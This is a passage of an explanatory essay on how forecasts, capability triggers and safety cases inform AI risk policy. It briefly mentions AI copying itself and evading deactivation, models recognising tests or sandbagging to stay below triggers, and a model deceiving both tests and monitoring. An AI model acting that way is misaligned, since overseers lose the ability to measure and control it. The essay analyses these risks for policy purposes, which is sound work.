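Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the effects of using numerical probabilities in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals. Contrary to what critics of numbers had predicted, people who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than people who read verbal ones, and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate participants.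 Training may reduce this overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports that in a study of 1,894 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

In government, numerical forecasts may never reach the person making the decision. A former British Treasury official writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that senior officials often send back advice containing raw percentages as too technical, and that some ministers couldn't read a graph properly. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blamed bureaucracy for the failure of earlier forecasting platforms in US intelligence and cited Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a success. The former official says Britain has since closed its internal forecasting market and US intelligence has ended its own.

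The same writer says that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and would rather have help finding the right questions than a more precise answer to someone else's question. The writer considers a probability most useful when two people in a meeting discover that theirs are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why. The writer later worked for the Swift Centre, which sells this kind of help, but people with other interests have reached similar views. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that a single probability is hard to act on, and that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want intelligence analysts to combine forecasts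 with structured methods of analysis.

Officials may not want careful causal explanations. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of invented programmes on housing, crime or staff wellbeing, and asked which they would recommend.

| Difference between programmes | Rise in chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
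| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 points |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 points (could be chance) |

An explanation of why the programme should work made very little difference. Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and none of the programmes concerned AI. Still, the results suggest that officials care a great deal about *r* and not much about how anyone knows it. Officials were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the description gave the effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points. Someone promoting an AI safety measure could use this by describing a cut in risk from 2% to 1% as "a 50% reduction" instead of "a reduction of one percentage point".

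Officials would do better to ask how firmly each number is known. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from analysts' confidence in it. Suppose *p* is 2%, and *r* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Adopting the measure gains 5 units if *r* is 0.5 and loses 3 if it is 0.1, an average gain of 1. If a trial could reveal *r* first, the official would adopt the measure only if *r* was 0.5, and the average gain would rise to 2.5. The trial is therefore worth up to 1.5 units. If *r* were already known to be 0.3, the measure would still gain 1 unit on average, but the trial would be worth nothing.

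### Policies that suit many estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. The table compares three invented policies, again assuming a loss of 1,000. Accident reporting also provides 1 unit of benefit unrelated to catastrophe, such as exposing faulty products.

| Policy | Cost | *r* | Net benefit if *p* = 0.12% | If *p* = 2% | If *p* = 20% |
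|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report AI accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Companies need a licence for powerful AI | 5 | 0.5 | −4.4 | 5 | 95 |
| Companies halt development | 50 | 0.8 | −49 | −34 | 110 |

Accident reporting does some good whoever is right about *p*. But if the risk is 20%, a government that relies on it alone does almost 100 units worse than one that halts development. A reader of the essay raised this objection, asking whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high.

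The government can choose a policy without agreeing on *p* by working out how far each option could fall short of the best one, then picking the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Licensing falls short by at most 15 units, a halt by about 50 and reporting by about 100, so this method favours licensing. If the highest credible estimate of *p* were 2%, it would favour reporting. The government still has to decide which forecasts are credible enough to include, and it still needs a causal explanation for every figure for *r*.

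People who disagree sharply about AI have found policies of this kind that they can all support. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, bring together the views behind AI 2027 and those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society much more gradually. Both sides favour independent audits, openness from developers and better government tracking of AI. They also want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself unmonitored.

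California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is mostly a policy of this kind. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Legislators didn't need to agree on a probability of extinction to pass it. But a reporting rule reduces the risk only if incidents give warning of worse ones and someone responds to the reports, and both are causal claims.

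### Rules triggered by capabilities

A company or government can also decide in advance what it will do if tests find that AI has a particular dangerous ability. The best crux from the adversarial collaboration could serve as such a trigger. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade deactivation, even the sceptics would put the risk at 1%, where the measure that costs 5 just breaks even. Both groups could therefore accept a rule to adopt the measure after such a finding, even though they disagree about how likely it is.

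OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for several dangerous abilities. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026), the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026), only a small group of testers would have its full hacking abilities. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The test result triggered the restrictions, but OpenAI could justify the release only by explaining why they would hold.

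Triggers also depend on forecasts, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the safeguards take a year to build. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so work on the safeguards has to start when AI reaches 20 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, as METR found for the period since 2024, work has to start at about nine hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk, and lets them use surveys and combined forecasts to do so. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

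Someone also has to explain why an ability is dangerous and whether a test would detect it. California's law leaves these judgements largely to the developers. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 setting up a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models and giving early access to them, so the US government may get more measurements of its own. A model that recognises tests or deliberately underperforms could also score below a trigger it should have set off.

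Finally, a company can abandon its commitment. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) describes how Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good while its rivals continue, so that *r* is close to zero. This is a prediction about how rivals would react, and it may be true, but a company in a race has an interest in believing it.

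### Safety cases

Triggers set when a company must act, but not what action would be enough. A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to write safety cases. The burden of proof is on the operator, who must persuade the regulator that the platform is safe.

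For AI, the argument might be that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that monitoring would stop it if it tried. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its tests have missed a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that monitoring would then fail, and a 20% chance that such a failure would end in disaster. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. But the tests and the monitoring might fail for the same reason. If the model has a 2% chance of deceiving both, with the same 20% chance of disaster, this adds 0.4 percentage points and makes the total about five times the company's figure. The company can use an explanation to identify which probabilities matter, but it still has to estimate them.

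Companies that sign the European code must give the EU's AI Office something close to a safety case, which justifies in detail why they consider a model's risks acceptable and describes the conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. Anthropic published an early example in 2025, a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. After many pages on the model's abilities and the company's safeguards, Anthropic judged the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". A reader who wanted to use that conclusion in the rule would have to guess a number for it.

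A long, orderly document can also hide that nobody has looked hard for problems. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years.
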